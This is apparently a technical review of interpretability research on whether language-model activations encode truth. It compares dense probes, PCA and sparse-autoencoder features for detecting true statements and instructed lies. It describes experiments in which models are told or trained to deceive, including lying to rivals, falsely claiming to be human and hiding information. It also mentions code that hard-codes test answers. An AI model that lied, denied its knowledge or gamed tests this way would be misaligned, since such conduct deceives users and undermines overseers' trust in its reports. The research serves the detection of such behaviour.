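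The models were told to judge each statement by answering only "True" or "False". One prompt described the model as an honest assistant and told it to judge correctly. Another described it as a dishonest assistant that "must always be deceptive" and told it to judge incorrectly. A third, neutral prompt assigned neither role. Of the ten datasets, six covered the topics from *Truth is Universal*, with negated and compound versions, and two contained number comparisons. The other two contained open-domain claims, with 4,450 statements written by GPT-3 from CommonClaim and 31,960 statements from CounterFact. One CommonClaim statement labeled "true" is "Bananas are believed to be one of the oldest fruits in the world".

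The table shows how often some of the models gave the correct answer.

| Model | Plain statements, told to be truthful | Plain statements, told to lie | CommonClaim, told to be truthful | CommonClaim, told to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1% | 10.3% | 77.0% | 29.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.9% | 15.9% | 78.6% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.5% | 60.2% | 78.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.0% | 49.4% | 72.7% | 50.1% |
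| Mistral-7B | 96.1% | 92.2% | 77.3% | 63.2% |

Long and colleagues say that all the models systematically reversed their answers, but on plain statements only Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B did. Mistral-7B mostly ignored the instruction. Gemma-2-2B was about 50% accurate, which could mean that it gave the same answer to nearly every statement. The researchers sensibly chose Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B when they examined activations at the last token before the answer.

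### Dense directions where PCA fails

Llama's first two principal components separated true from false statements about cities under all three prompts, from around layer 8 to the last layer. They did not separate true from false claims in CommonClaim or CounterFact.

Long and colleagues trained the dense probes, logistic regression and TTPD (the method that allows for negation), on labelled plain and negated statements, separately for each layer and prompt. They then tested the probes on fourteen other sets: twelve of compound statements and the two open-domain sets. The appendix gives only averages, apparently for these fourteen sets. The table shows them at the layers the paper singles out.

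| Prompt | Llama, layer 16, TTPD | Llama, layer 16, logistic | Gemma, layer 21, TTPD | Gemma, layer 21, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 82.6% | 77.2% | 82.5% | 72.4% |
| Neutral | 85.6% | 74.9% | 84.7% | 70.0% |
| Deceptive | 79.2% | 71.3% | 84.2% | 76.3% |

These averages are weak evidence of how well the probes work on open-domain claims. A probe could score at chance on both open-domain sets and still reach the best average, 85.6%, if it averaged about 92% on the other twelve. The paper says that the probes still work on open-domain claims but gives no separate figures.

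The model's own answers provide better evidence. Llama answers "True" if that word gets a higher score than "False". It computes each score as a weighted sum of the same rescaled activation, so the comparison is itself a projection onto one dense direction:

$$\text{score}_{\text{True}}-\text{score}_{\text{False}}=(u_{\text{True}}-u_{\text{False}})^\top N(x) ,$$

where $u$ is a word's output vector and $N$ rescales the final activation. Under the neutral prompt, Llama answered 76.3% of CommonClaim and 74.9% of CounterFact correctly. In the last layer, then, at least one dense direction separates true from false claims about that well, although the two principal components do not. PCA failed because it looks for large variance without labels, and this tells us nothing against dense directions in general.

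### A different contrast for the sparse features

For the sparse analysis, Long and colleagues averaged the SAE features over a whole dataset under each prompt. Let $\bar f_T$ and $\bar f_D$ be the averages for the truthful and deceptive prompts. They measured the distance between the two and their cosine similarity,

$$\|\bar f_D-\bar f_T\|_2 ,\qquad \frac{\bar f_D\cdot\bar f_T}{\|\bar f_D\|\,\|\bar f_T\|} ,$$

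and also the overlap, which is the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. In Llama, the cosine and the overlap fell sharply between layers 10 and 16, on city statements and on CommonClaim alike. Between the truthful and neutral prompts, the cosine stayed above 0.95 and the overlap above 0.80.

They then looked for the features whose average activation changed most between the truthful and deceptive prompts, $|\bar f_{D,j}-\bar f_{T,j}|$. On CommonClaim, the top two in layers 16 and 32 separated the two prompts with little overlap. The features they highlight at layer 16 were active almost only under the truthful prompt, and those at layer 32 mainly under the deceptive one. Each layer has its own dictionary, so these are different features, and what the paper describes as a flip is not a change in any one feature's behaviour.

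The larger problem is that the researchers judged PCA on whether it separated true statements from false ones, but chose the SAE features for separating the truthful prompt from the deceptive one. A feature that is active at strength 3 on every statement under the deceptive prompt and inactive under the truthful one would top their ranking, even if it only responded to the word "dishonest". Its AUROC would be 1 for telling the prompts apart but 0.5 for telling true statements from false ones.

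The ranking would also miss a feature that did flip. Suppose a feature is active at strength 2 on true statements and inactive on false ones, and the instruction to lie reverses this. If half the statements are true, as in CommonClaim, its average is 1 under both prompts and its measured change is zero. The distance and cosine would miss the flip too, because they use the same averages. The large shifts in the middle layers therefore show that the instruction changes the activations, but not that it reverses the model's representation of truth.

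A simple dense rival would be the difference between the average activations under the two prompts. The SAE analysis already contains an approximation to it. A decoder only adds features up, and its offset cancels in the subtraction, so

$$\bar x_D-\bar x_T\approx(\bar f_D-\bar f_T)\,W_{\text{dec}} .$$

The sparse shift is the dense contrastive direction written as a list of features, apart from reconstruction error. The list can be useful because a researcher can look up which other texts activate each feature. In Llama, the reconstruction error may be larger than usual because the dictionaries were trained on the base model, while the activations came from the instruction-tuned one.

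### How weak a rival two components are

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on labelled data using different numbers of principal components. Four Gemma 3 models answered 1,000 factual questions under honest and deceptive system prompts. The probes used the activation at the last token of each reply to classify the system prompt as honest or deceptive. The table gives their AUROCs.

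| Input to the probe | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 component | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 components | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 components | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| Full activation | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

A logistic regression on the full activation scores each reply along a single direction, and it is nearly perfect. Kumar concludes from the first row that no single direction encodes deception, but that row shows only that the direction of greatest variance is the wrong one. With labels and five components, rather than the two that a plot can show, PCA recovers most of the contrast.

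These probes also seem to detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. In 29 to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer. The 4B model's probe scored 0.998 where the model had lied and 0.999 where it had not, and the 27B model's probe scored 1.000 and 0.998, so the probes do not identify false answers. Kumar notes that these results are consistent with detecting either an intention to deceive or just the prompt.

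The probes also failed to recognise statements that contradict the model's beliefs. Kumar tested them on examples from MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's statements with an estimate of what it believes. They scored 0.217, 0.215, 0.753 and 0.147 in the four models, from smallest to largest. Three of these scores are well below chance, so whatever the probes had learned from the prompts was often reversed in MASK.

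To compare the methods fairly, researchers would need to treat the truth of a statement and the instruction to lie as separate contrasts, both for dense directions and for sparse autoencoder features. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) does this for dense directions. It computes one mean difference between true and false statements and another between instructions to lie and matched honest prompts, with 200 pairs for each and no shared content. Researchers could select sparse autoencoder features by the same two contrasts and test them on new statements.

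### Contradictions and paradoxes in Gemma 3

Impossible statements pose a related problem, because a model may register that something is wrong without representing what is wrong. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) examined this in Gemma 3 4B, starting with 17 cases such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. Each case had one standard statement, three rewordings and a coherent control, such as "A square is drawn inside a circle". The model had to classify each of the 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined.

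The model gave the expected label to 47 of the statements and labeled 58 as paradoxes, including half of the contradictions. When Lee merged the three incoherent labels, the model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on coherent and incoherent statements, was 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5.

A dense probe did better, reaching a balanced accuracy of 0.79 at layer 18 (p = 0.018 after correction for the 35 depths tested). A baseline using only token count reached 0.54, and classifiers given only the words or letter sequences reached at most 0.52. Lee used the activation just before the answer and kept all five statements of a case together when splitting the data, so that no probe could train on one wording and be tested on another.

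This is reasonable evidence for a signal beyond surface form, though only the coherent statements were controls. The advantage over the model's own answers is less certain because there were only 17 coherent statements. Classifying one of them differently changes balanced accuracy by about 0.03, so four could account for the gap.

Lee used PCA only for plots, which was wise because the first component at layer 12 measured the length of the activation vector. It correlated with that length at 0.99995 and explained 92.2% of the variance. After Lee scaled every vector to the same length, the first component's share fell to 26.1%. The four labels did not form separate clusters in any of the layers shown. A probe found a signal in the same activations, so the lack of clusters again means that the signal accounts for little of the variance, not that it is absent.

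The SAE features came from layer 12, where the dense probe reached only 0.69. Lee chose two features per label from a dictionary of 16,384 and plotted their activity on the same 85 statements. One was active on 9% of the paradoxes, which is 3 of 32, and on nothing else. Such a feature is easy to find by chance. If a feature is active on three statements at random, the probability that all three are paradoxes is

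$$\frac{32\cdot31\cdot30}{85\cdot84\cdot83}\approx0.05 ,$$

so among a few hundred features that are active on three statements, we would expect a dozen or more like it. The three statements could also be rewordings of the same paradox, in which case the feature may respond to its subject. Several of the other chosen features correlated strongly with vector length, at up to 0.91. Lee presents them all as candidates for further study, which is as much as the design supports.

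The labels also mark consistency, not truth. "Paris is in Japan" is false but coherent, so a coherence direction need not resemble a truth direction. Testing how the two are related would require ordinary falsehoods alongside the impossible statements. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) describes a study with somewhat finer categories, in which Lepori and colleagues compared activations for pairs of commonplace, improbable and impossible sentences. Their contrastive method needs no sparse dictionary.

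### A changed belief or a prepared answer

If a direction marks a statement as true under an honest prompt but false under an instruction to lie, the model's belief may have changed, or the direction may represent the answer the model is about to give. On honest prompts, the model's answer matches its belief, so a probe trained on those prompts could learn either.

Long and colleagues' probes cannot settle this. Under the deceptive prompt, the researchers used the answers the model was told to give as labels, which are the truth labels reversed. Reversing the labels of a logistic regression reverses the sign of its weights but does not change its accuracy. A high score could therefore equally mean that the model represents the truth or that it represents the lie it is about to tell. The paper argues that the factual signal survives because a single boundary predicts the instructed answer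 under all three prompts. But the researchers trained a separate probe for each prompt, and a boundary that predicted the instructed answer under all three would be tracking that answer rather than the facts.

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, compared honest and lying conditions more directly. They used true-false statements that a smaller model had classified correctly and confidently, so LLaMA-2-70B could very probably classify them correctly too. They trained probes on the outputs of attention heads just before the model's answer. Up to about layer 23, many probes trained on honest prompts also worked on lying prompts. In later layers, the probe weights from the two conditions pointed in opposite directions, and the accuracy of some transferred probes fell to about 10%. The researchers suggest that the model first computes whether the statement is true and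 then negates the result. If so, the reversal comes from preparing the answer, and the earlier layers still represent the model's own assessment of whether the statement is true.

A controlled game shows how completely the two signals can be confused. In the experiments of Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give a rival the opposite. The letters that stand for 0 and 1 change on every trial, so a probe cannot succeed by predicting a particular letter. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same. A probe trained only on allies therefore gets identical labels for both, and on rivals its scores must satisfy

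$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}}=1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} .$$

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it always lied to rivals. A probe trained only on last-layer activations for allies scored 0.006 at reading the true bit for rivals. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the near-zero score was not evidence that the model had lost the true bit or changed its belief. The second probe was trained on about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels.

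The second probe might only read a copy of the bit from the prompt, which would hardly be a belief. Another version therefore made the model work out the bit by comparing two quantities under a rule that varied. On an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the probe scored at chance up to layer 16, and then its score rose to 1.000. The model had evidently computed the bit, which stayed readable in later layers on trials with rivals. But this model lied on only some of those trials, and Jayabahu does not claim to have found a belief.

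Failed lies, in which a model tells the truth despite being instructed to lie, can also separate the effect of the instruction from that of the answer. *Representations in Motion* (2026) compares the paths of activations through the layers for failed lies, successful lies and honest answers. Failed lies stayed close to successful lies along an axis from honest to lying prompts, but close to honest answers along an axis from successful to failed lies. They matched neither group along the true-false axis, so neither the instruction nor the answer alone explains the activations' positions on that axis.

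Even a probe that identifies the true answer when the model lies may be tracking what is true rather than what the model believes. Testing the probe on the Sydney misconception would distinguish the two, even in a model that lies whenever a prompt tells it to.

| Statement | True in the world | Believed by the model | Answer when lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | "False" |
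| Paris is in Japan | no | no | "True" |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | no | yes | "False" |

One could train a probe on facts the model knows, using both honest and deceptive prompts so that the probe cannot rely on the answer the model is about to give. The probe could then be tested on such misconceptions. CommonClaim may already contain some, since Llama-3.1-8B misjudged about 1,020 of its statements under the truthful prompt, though some of those errors will be guesses or the result of doubtful labels.

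## Sparse features against dense probes on the same labels

A fair comparison tests sparse features and dense probes on the same labels, at the same token and layer. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on 113 two-class datasets. The tasks include deciding whether an answer to a science question is right, whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and whether a headline ran on the front page. The team used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token, and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

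To build a sparse probe, they computed each SAE feature's average activation in the two classes and kept the $k$ features with the largest difference,

$$\left|\bar a_j^{(1)}-\bar a_j^{(0)}\right| ,$$

with $k$ set to 16 or 128. They then trained a logistic regression on those features. Five baselines used the raw activation: logistic regression, logistic regression on up to 100 principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Logistic regression on the whole activation was most often the best of the five, ahead of the version that used principal components.

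### Testing a whole toolkit

With several SAE probes and 113 datasets, some SAE probe will beat the baselines somewhere by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether a researcher who already had the baselines would gain by adding SAE probes. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best score on validation data and recorded that method's score on separate test data. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with SAE probes added. The benefit of the SAE probes is

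$$\text{AUROC}^{\text{test}}_{\text{with SAE}}-\text{AUROC}^{\text{test}}_{\text{without SAE}} .$$

Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. A researcher who chooses by validation score picks the SAE probe, and the test score is 0.02 lower than it would have been with logistic regression. If the SAE probe had scored lower on validation data, the researcher would have kept logistic regression and its test score of 0.89.

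With plenty of balanced, correct labels, the researchers picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. They had expected this, because a dense probe has the information it needs and enough data to use it. They hoped SAE probes would do better under harder conditions.

### Four harder settings

A dense probe has to fit thousands of weights, even when it has only a handful of labeled examples. If one of the SAE's features already represents the concept, a probe on those features only has to find that one. But finding it also takes data. If each of 16,000 features were active on a random half of the inputs, about 16 of them would match the labels of ten examples perfectly by chance ($16{,}000/2^{10}$). Real features are inactive on most inputs, which makes exact matches rarer, but a small sample still leaves many candidates that look equally good. Kantamneni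 and colleagues tested whether SAE features help when labels are scarce, using 2 to 1,024 training examples.

To test unbalanced classes, the researchers varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. A feature that is active only when the concept is present should identify the rare class no matter how many examples the other class has.

For wrong labels, they flipped up to half the labels at random. A probe with few inputs has less capacity to memorise the errors. But random errors do little lasting harm to a dense direction either. If a share $f$ of the labels in two equal classes is flipped, the expected difference in means becomes

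$$(1-2f)(\mu^+-\mu^-) ,$$

which is shorter but points the same way. Logistic regression need not behave exactly like this, but with enough examples it too can average out random errors.

Eight tasks tested the probes on shifted data, meaning text of a different kind from the training text. For example, the test sentences were translated, or historical figures were replaced with cartoon characters. A feature for the concept itself should still work on such text, while a dense probe may have relied on patterns found only in the training text.

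In the toolkit test, SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement when labels were few or classes were unbalanced. When labels are wrong or the data has shifted, validation scores are a poor guide to test scores, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average in both settings. The main results were similar in Llama-3.1-8B, though the researchers did not repeat the shifted-data test on that model.

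A single feature detected the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99 or higher in English text, but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French. The feature was inactive on the French phrase, so it represented the English words rather than the idea. A "true statement" feature could have a similar limit that its description would not reveal.

Removing features that seemed irrelevant helped only a little. Kantamneni and colleagues had one language model describe each feature and another rank the descriptions by relevance. Using only the top-ranked features raised scores on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 in two tasks and did not help in a third. In the living-room task, the feature ranked last, which was described as representing laboratory equipment, did slightly better on French than the feature ranked first.

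### Datasets about truth and factual knowledge

The table gives AUROCs for five tasks about truth or factual knowledge. The sparse probe uses 128 features from a dictionary with about 408 active features per token. The PCA probe joins 20 principal components from every token of the text.

| What the probe predicts | Logistic regression | SAE features | PCA, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer about physical common sense is right | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.541 |
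| A common-sense claim is true | 0.695 | 0.708 | 0.554 |
| A person is a politician | 0.981 | 0.959 | 0.878 |
| An athlete plays basketball | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| A place is in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.755 |

The SAE features score 0.007 to 0.035 lower than the dense probes in four of the tasks and 0.013 higher in the other. They evidently contain much of the information about truth, though slightly less of it in a usable form. PCA does well at identifying basketball players and poorly at telling right answers from wrong ones, which fits the earlier finding that truth accounts for little of the variance in ordinary text. But the comparison is not a clean test of PCA, because the number of inputs grows with the length of the text and the classifier can easily overfit.

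These scores come from a follow-up in which probes could also combine information from several tokens. When both methods used only the last token, SAE probes beat logistic regression on one of the 46 datasets (2.2%), the common-sense claims. Taking each SAE feature's highest activation anywhere in the text raised the share of SAE wins to 19.6%. Kantamneni and colleagues then let the dense probe use several tokens too, by learning which ones to weight most, and the share fell to 8.7%.

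Logistic regression scored at least 0.99 on 21 of those 46 datasets, so another method had almost no room to improve the average. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that SAE features are no substitute for a dense probe than that they never add anything.

### Hidden states and SAE features on deception

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found a smaller gap, but most of its probes hardly worked. It used layer 31 of Gemma-2-27B and a dictionary of 131,072 features. It trained the probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four kinds of lie from another benchmark. In one, the model had to persuade a user of something false about itself, for example that it was human. In another, it hid the user's gender. In the other two, it responded to harmful requests by giving a wrong answer or by denying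 that it knew how to do something.

The table gives AUROCs as dense/SAE. The last column comes from separate probes, each trained and tested on one kind of lie, using activations from after the model was asked whether it had been deceptive.

| Kind of lie | Logistic regression | Difference in means | Quadratic classifier | Trained on the same lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself | 0.67/0.67 | 0.53/0.63 | 0.69/0.66 | 0.92/0.92 |
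| Hidden gender | 0.51/0.46 | 0.44/0.45 | 0.48/0.43 | 0.77/0.78 |
| Wrong answer | 0.48/0.48 | 0.48/0.49 | 0.51/0.52 | 0.61/0.61 |
| Denied knowledge | 0.35/0.31 | 0.37/0.34 | 0.54/0.48 | 0.79/0.76 |

Averaged over all seven probes and four test sets, the dense activations scored 0.54 and the SAE features 0.53. Excluding the probes trained on the same lies, the averages were 0.50 and 0.49. Both methods scored at chance, so this comparison cannot show which basis is better.

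For denied knowledge, logistic regression scores 0.31 on SAE features and 0.35 on dense activations. Both scores are below chance, but the SAE score is further from 0.5, so the SAE features separate the groups slightly better, with the sign reversed.

The last column is more informative because those probes do find a signal. They average 0.77 on both representations, so this dictionary seems to preserve most of what a probe can use. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests and examined only one layer for this comparison. Their sparse probes also appear to have used the whole dictionary, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used at most 128 features. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence about whether a few features are enough to detect a lie.

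### What the SAE discards

An SAE probe can do worse because the dictionary has lost part of the signal, or because the probe uses too few of the features that carry it. Both problems follow from how an SAE represents an activation. If $\hat x$ is the SAE's reconstruction, a dense probe's score splits into two parts:

$$w^\top x=w^\top\hat x+w^\top(x-\hat x) .$$

Anything that reads only the reconstruction misses the second part. That part can include the signal the probe needs if the signal has little variance, as truth does in the earlier worked example.

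Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this loss by training probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user had harmful intent. Probes on the SAE's reconstruction did slightly worse than probes on the original activations, so the reconstruction had lost some relevant information. Part of that loss may depend on the SAE's training data, because training the SAE further on the model's own conversations improved its probes, though they still did worse than the dense ones.

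Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also attribute the SAEs' poor results on detecting concepts to the reconstruction containing less information than the activation it approximates. This explanation is incomplete, because a classifier with less information can still do better on new data if the lost information was mostly irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped for this result.

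The number of features matters even if the SAE loses nothing. Suppose 400 independent features each differ between true and false statements by 0.15 standard deviations. If their activations are roughly normal, adding up $k$ of them gives

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.15\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Features used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
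| 16 | 0.66 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 400 | 0.98 |

A dense probe can read all 400 features with one projection if their directions do not interfere much and the training set is large enough, but a probe limited to 16 features misses the rest even if it picks the best ones. The same problem would also affect the single GPT-2 feature for correctness and the three-feature predictor of errors in Llama.

Kantamneni and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On almost every dataset, the probe's score rose as they added features, usually smoothly. Dictionaries with more active features per token also gave better probes, but total dictionary size hardly mattered.

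Searching for good combinations also takes a lot of computation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) builds combinations of up to five features for detecting whether a question is answerable. At each step it extends the 50 best combinations with each of the 500 best single features, producing at most 25,000 new candidates. There are about 255 billion possible sets of five from those 500 features. This shortcut can miss features that are useful only together.

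Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B and found that the newer ones had not solved the problem. The designs ranged from the original SAE of 2023 to the Matryoshka SAE of December 2024, which learns coarse and fine features together. Newer designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Discovery instead of classification

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that probing and steering are the wrong uses of SAEs, because the researcher already knows the concept and can supply examples of it. SAEs are most useful when the researcher does not know which concept matters. The SAE provides a list of candidate concepts, and the researcher can pick the ones that predict an outcome.

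In one of Peng and colleagues' main examples, Movva and colleagues studied why some headlines attract more readers. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked features that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe each one. The descriptions became hypotheses, such as that headlines about protest attract more readers. Anyone can check such a hypothesis by labelling the headlines without the SAE. Peng and colleagues argue that an unreliable feature therefore does less damage here than in a classifier, where its errors become wrong answers.

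Smith and colleagues found this use helpful in their work on harmful intent. One of the best features responded to question marks, because the harmless examples included questions and the harmful ones were all instructions. They cleaned the data before comparing the probes, which probably helped the dense probe too, so their comparison understates what the SAE contributed.

Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar discovery in a dataset of human and AI-generated text. A feature that mainly responded to punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI text more often ended in a full stop. They later found the same flaw without an SAE, by running the logistic regression over millions of tokens of ordinary text and looking at where it scored highest. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels add that the SAE tools were much easier to use, and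 that the dense method might miss the second or third most important cue.

A third case concerns wrong labels that are not random. In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one SAE feature was active on many clearly ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the original labels. On those sentences, the feature agreed with the majority vote more often than logistic regression did.

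This result is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing would be right on half of the mislabelled sentences, whereas a probe that had learned the labels perfectly would be wrong on all of them. The feature and logistic regression were about equally accurate overall, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. The case is still relevant to belief, because truth labels differ systematically from a model's beliefs wherever the model holds a misconception, and a flexible probe can learn to follow the labels there.

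A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected to the whole comparison because the model's own concept may differ slightly from the one in the labels. An SAE feature could then represent the model's concept well and still score worse than a dense probe. Suppose a feature tracks a model's beliefs perfectly, and the model is wrong about 10% of true statements and 10% of false ones. The feature's AUROC for truth would be 0.90. A dense probe that also uses cues in the wording might reach 0.95, and so score higher on a benchmark labelled by truth even though it tracks the model's beliefs less accurately. The commenter suggested predicting the model's later behaviour instead of the labels.

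Marks, who wrote *The Geometry of Truth* with Tegmark, made a broader version of this objection in the same discussion. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not give sparse probes that generalise better than dense ones, and that these experiments therefore do not test how well an SAE decomposes activations. Neel Nanda, who worked on both the benchmark and the Google DeepMind study, replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggests the SAE missed the right concepts. The team gave SAEs lower priority partly because of failures in other tasks and known defects in the features.

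Marks sees more promise for sparse features in cases where no available data separate two signals. One of his examples is a model that might give either its own best answer or the answer it predicts the user would consider correct. If the two agree on every labelled example, no dense probe can learn from the labels which one to follow. A researcher who could inspect the sparse features might remove those that represent the user's opinion.

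Marks and colleagues had tried this approach on a simpler problem, removing gender information from a classifier that predicted people's occupations from their biographies. They chose which features to remove by inspecting them, without labels that separated gender from occupation. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed. Deleting words would not help with beliefs, because a model can produce the same sentence whether it believes it or is repeating it to please someone.

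## Signals that can be read and signals the model uses

A probe can show that activations contain some information even if later layers never use it. Suppose the second coordinate of an activation is +3 for true statements and −3 for false ones, while the first coordinate, $x_1$, varies independently of truth. Later layers compute the score for "True" minus the score for "False" as $2x_1$. The direction (0, 1) separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 1. For a false statement at (1, −3), the score difference is 2, so the model answers "True", and it still does if we change the activation to (1, 7). Subtracting 2 from the first coordinate changes the answer to "False", although that coordinate has an AUROC of 0.5.

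More generally, if $M(x)$ is the score that decides the answer, a small push of size $\alpha$ along a direction $v$ changes it by about

$$\alpha\,\nabla M(x)^\top v .$$

A high AUROC does not guarantee any effect on $M$, because the AUROC depends only on how the examples lie along $v$, while the gradient $\nabla M$ depends on the layers above. Unused signals can easily persist because each layer adds to the residual stream, and what it writes stays there until a later layer cancels it.

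Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition, one of their four conditions for belief, rules out a signal that can be read but that the model does not use. The direction (0, 1) could meet the other three by being accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, yet the model would give the same answers without it. When pushing the activations along a direction fails to change the model's answers, that is weaker evidence that the signal is unused, since the model may use it for something the experiment did not test. For example, a model could make no use of its truth signal when grading a sentence but still use it when recommending an umbrella.

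### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an SAE to find which parts of a truth probe affect a model's answers. They asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge plain and negated statements on six topics as "True" or "False", and instructed it to answer incorrectly. They therefore studied what the model answers when told to lie, which may not match what it believes.

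Their probe was $t_G$, the general truth direction from *Truth is Universal*. At layer 20 it separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, even though the model had been told to lie. They decided against logistic regression because the features it relied on changed with the strength of the penalty on large weights. The version with the strongest penalty and the version with no penalty shared only about 4 of their top 30 features, although both classified almost perfectly.

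The researchers ranked the SAE's 16,384 features in two ways:

$$|w^\top d_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E\left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}\right| ,$$

where $w$ is the probe, $d_i$ is a feature's direction and $a_i$ is its activation. The first measures how closely the feature lines up with the probe, and the second how much a small change in the feature would affect the answer. The top 100 features of the two rankings had 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

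"Shared" features were near the top of both rankings. "Probe-only" features ranked high for the probe but not for the model's answer. Tiwari and colleagues removed each group by subtracting its contribution from the residual stream, and did the same with random features as a control. They also tried a learned selection that reproduces the probe's score and so accounts for how active each feature is. The table shows the results of removing 16 features at a time.

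| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Learned selection | 17.6% | 40% |
| Shared | 12.1% | 5% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output three times as much as the shared features did, but flipped half as many answers. Alignment is therefore a poor guide to which features the model uses. The learned selection did well on both measures, so a probe can still help find influential features if one also considers how active they are.

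In the paper's main comparison, removing shared features flipped 27% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 6%, but the 27% comes from removing 54 features. On statements that the researchers had not used for the rankings, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Part of the gap also comes from the selection method, because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on this same answer. Results for the highest-gradient features show, however, that a steep gradient alone was not enough to flip answers. To first order, removing a feature changes the answer score by $-a_i\,\partial M/\partial a_i$, so removing an inactive feature has no effect even if its gradient is steep.

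Tiwari and colleagues also removed the whole truth direction $t_G$, which flipped 18.1% of the answers. They conclude that the shared features account for two thirds of its effect. This is doubtful because removing the shared features changed the probe's reading by only 5%. If the features acted through $t_G$, so small a change should have had far less effect than removing $t_G$. The features probably affect the answer mostly through parts of their directions that the probe does not read.

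Almost all the flips were also from "True" to "False". In one sample of 800 statements, the model answered "True" to 710 before any intervention. Removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so about 74 of the 90 flips turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the loss of evidence for truth. Alternatively, the model's answers to true statements may have been the easiest to change, because the instruction to lie conflicted with its tendency to say "True". Any intervention that made "False" more likely would then change those answers first.

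A second test shows that an SAE can miss most of the signal. Tiwari and colleagues applied the method to a probe on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that detects code written to pass the visible tests by hard-coding their answers. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's score. Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed about a third of its predictions on the reconstruction but almost none on the original activations. Without this check, researchers might have concluded that the probe's signal had no effect on the model, even though the experiment had barely changed that signal.

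### The best probe and the best push

Even a signal that the model does use may respond poorly to a push along the probe. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a family of dense directions,

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu^+-\mu^-) ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes. When $\lambda$ is large, $w_\lambda$ is the difference in means. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the direction tilts to cancel variation that has nothing to do with the concept, much as logistic regression does.

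For example, suppose the activation of a statement is $(t+n,\,n)$, where $t$ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and $n$ is noise with a standard deviation of 3. The difference in means points along (1, 0), where the noise limits the AUROC to 0.68. The direction (1, −1) cancels the noise and reaches an AUROC of 1. If later layers read only the first coordinate, (1, −1) is still the worse steering direction, because a push of length 1 along it changes that coordinate by only 0.71, compared with 1 for the same push along (1, 0). If later layers instead subtracted the second coordinate from the first, (1, −1) would also steer better.

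Sadeghi and Becker studied truthfulness and sentiment in three instruction-tuned models, using TruthfulQA answers and Yelp reviews. They measured steering for truthfulness by how much it raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same average amount.

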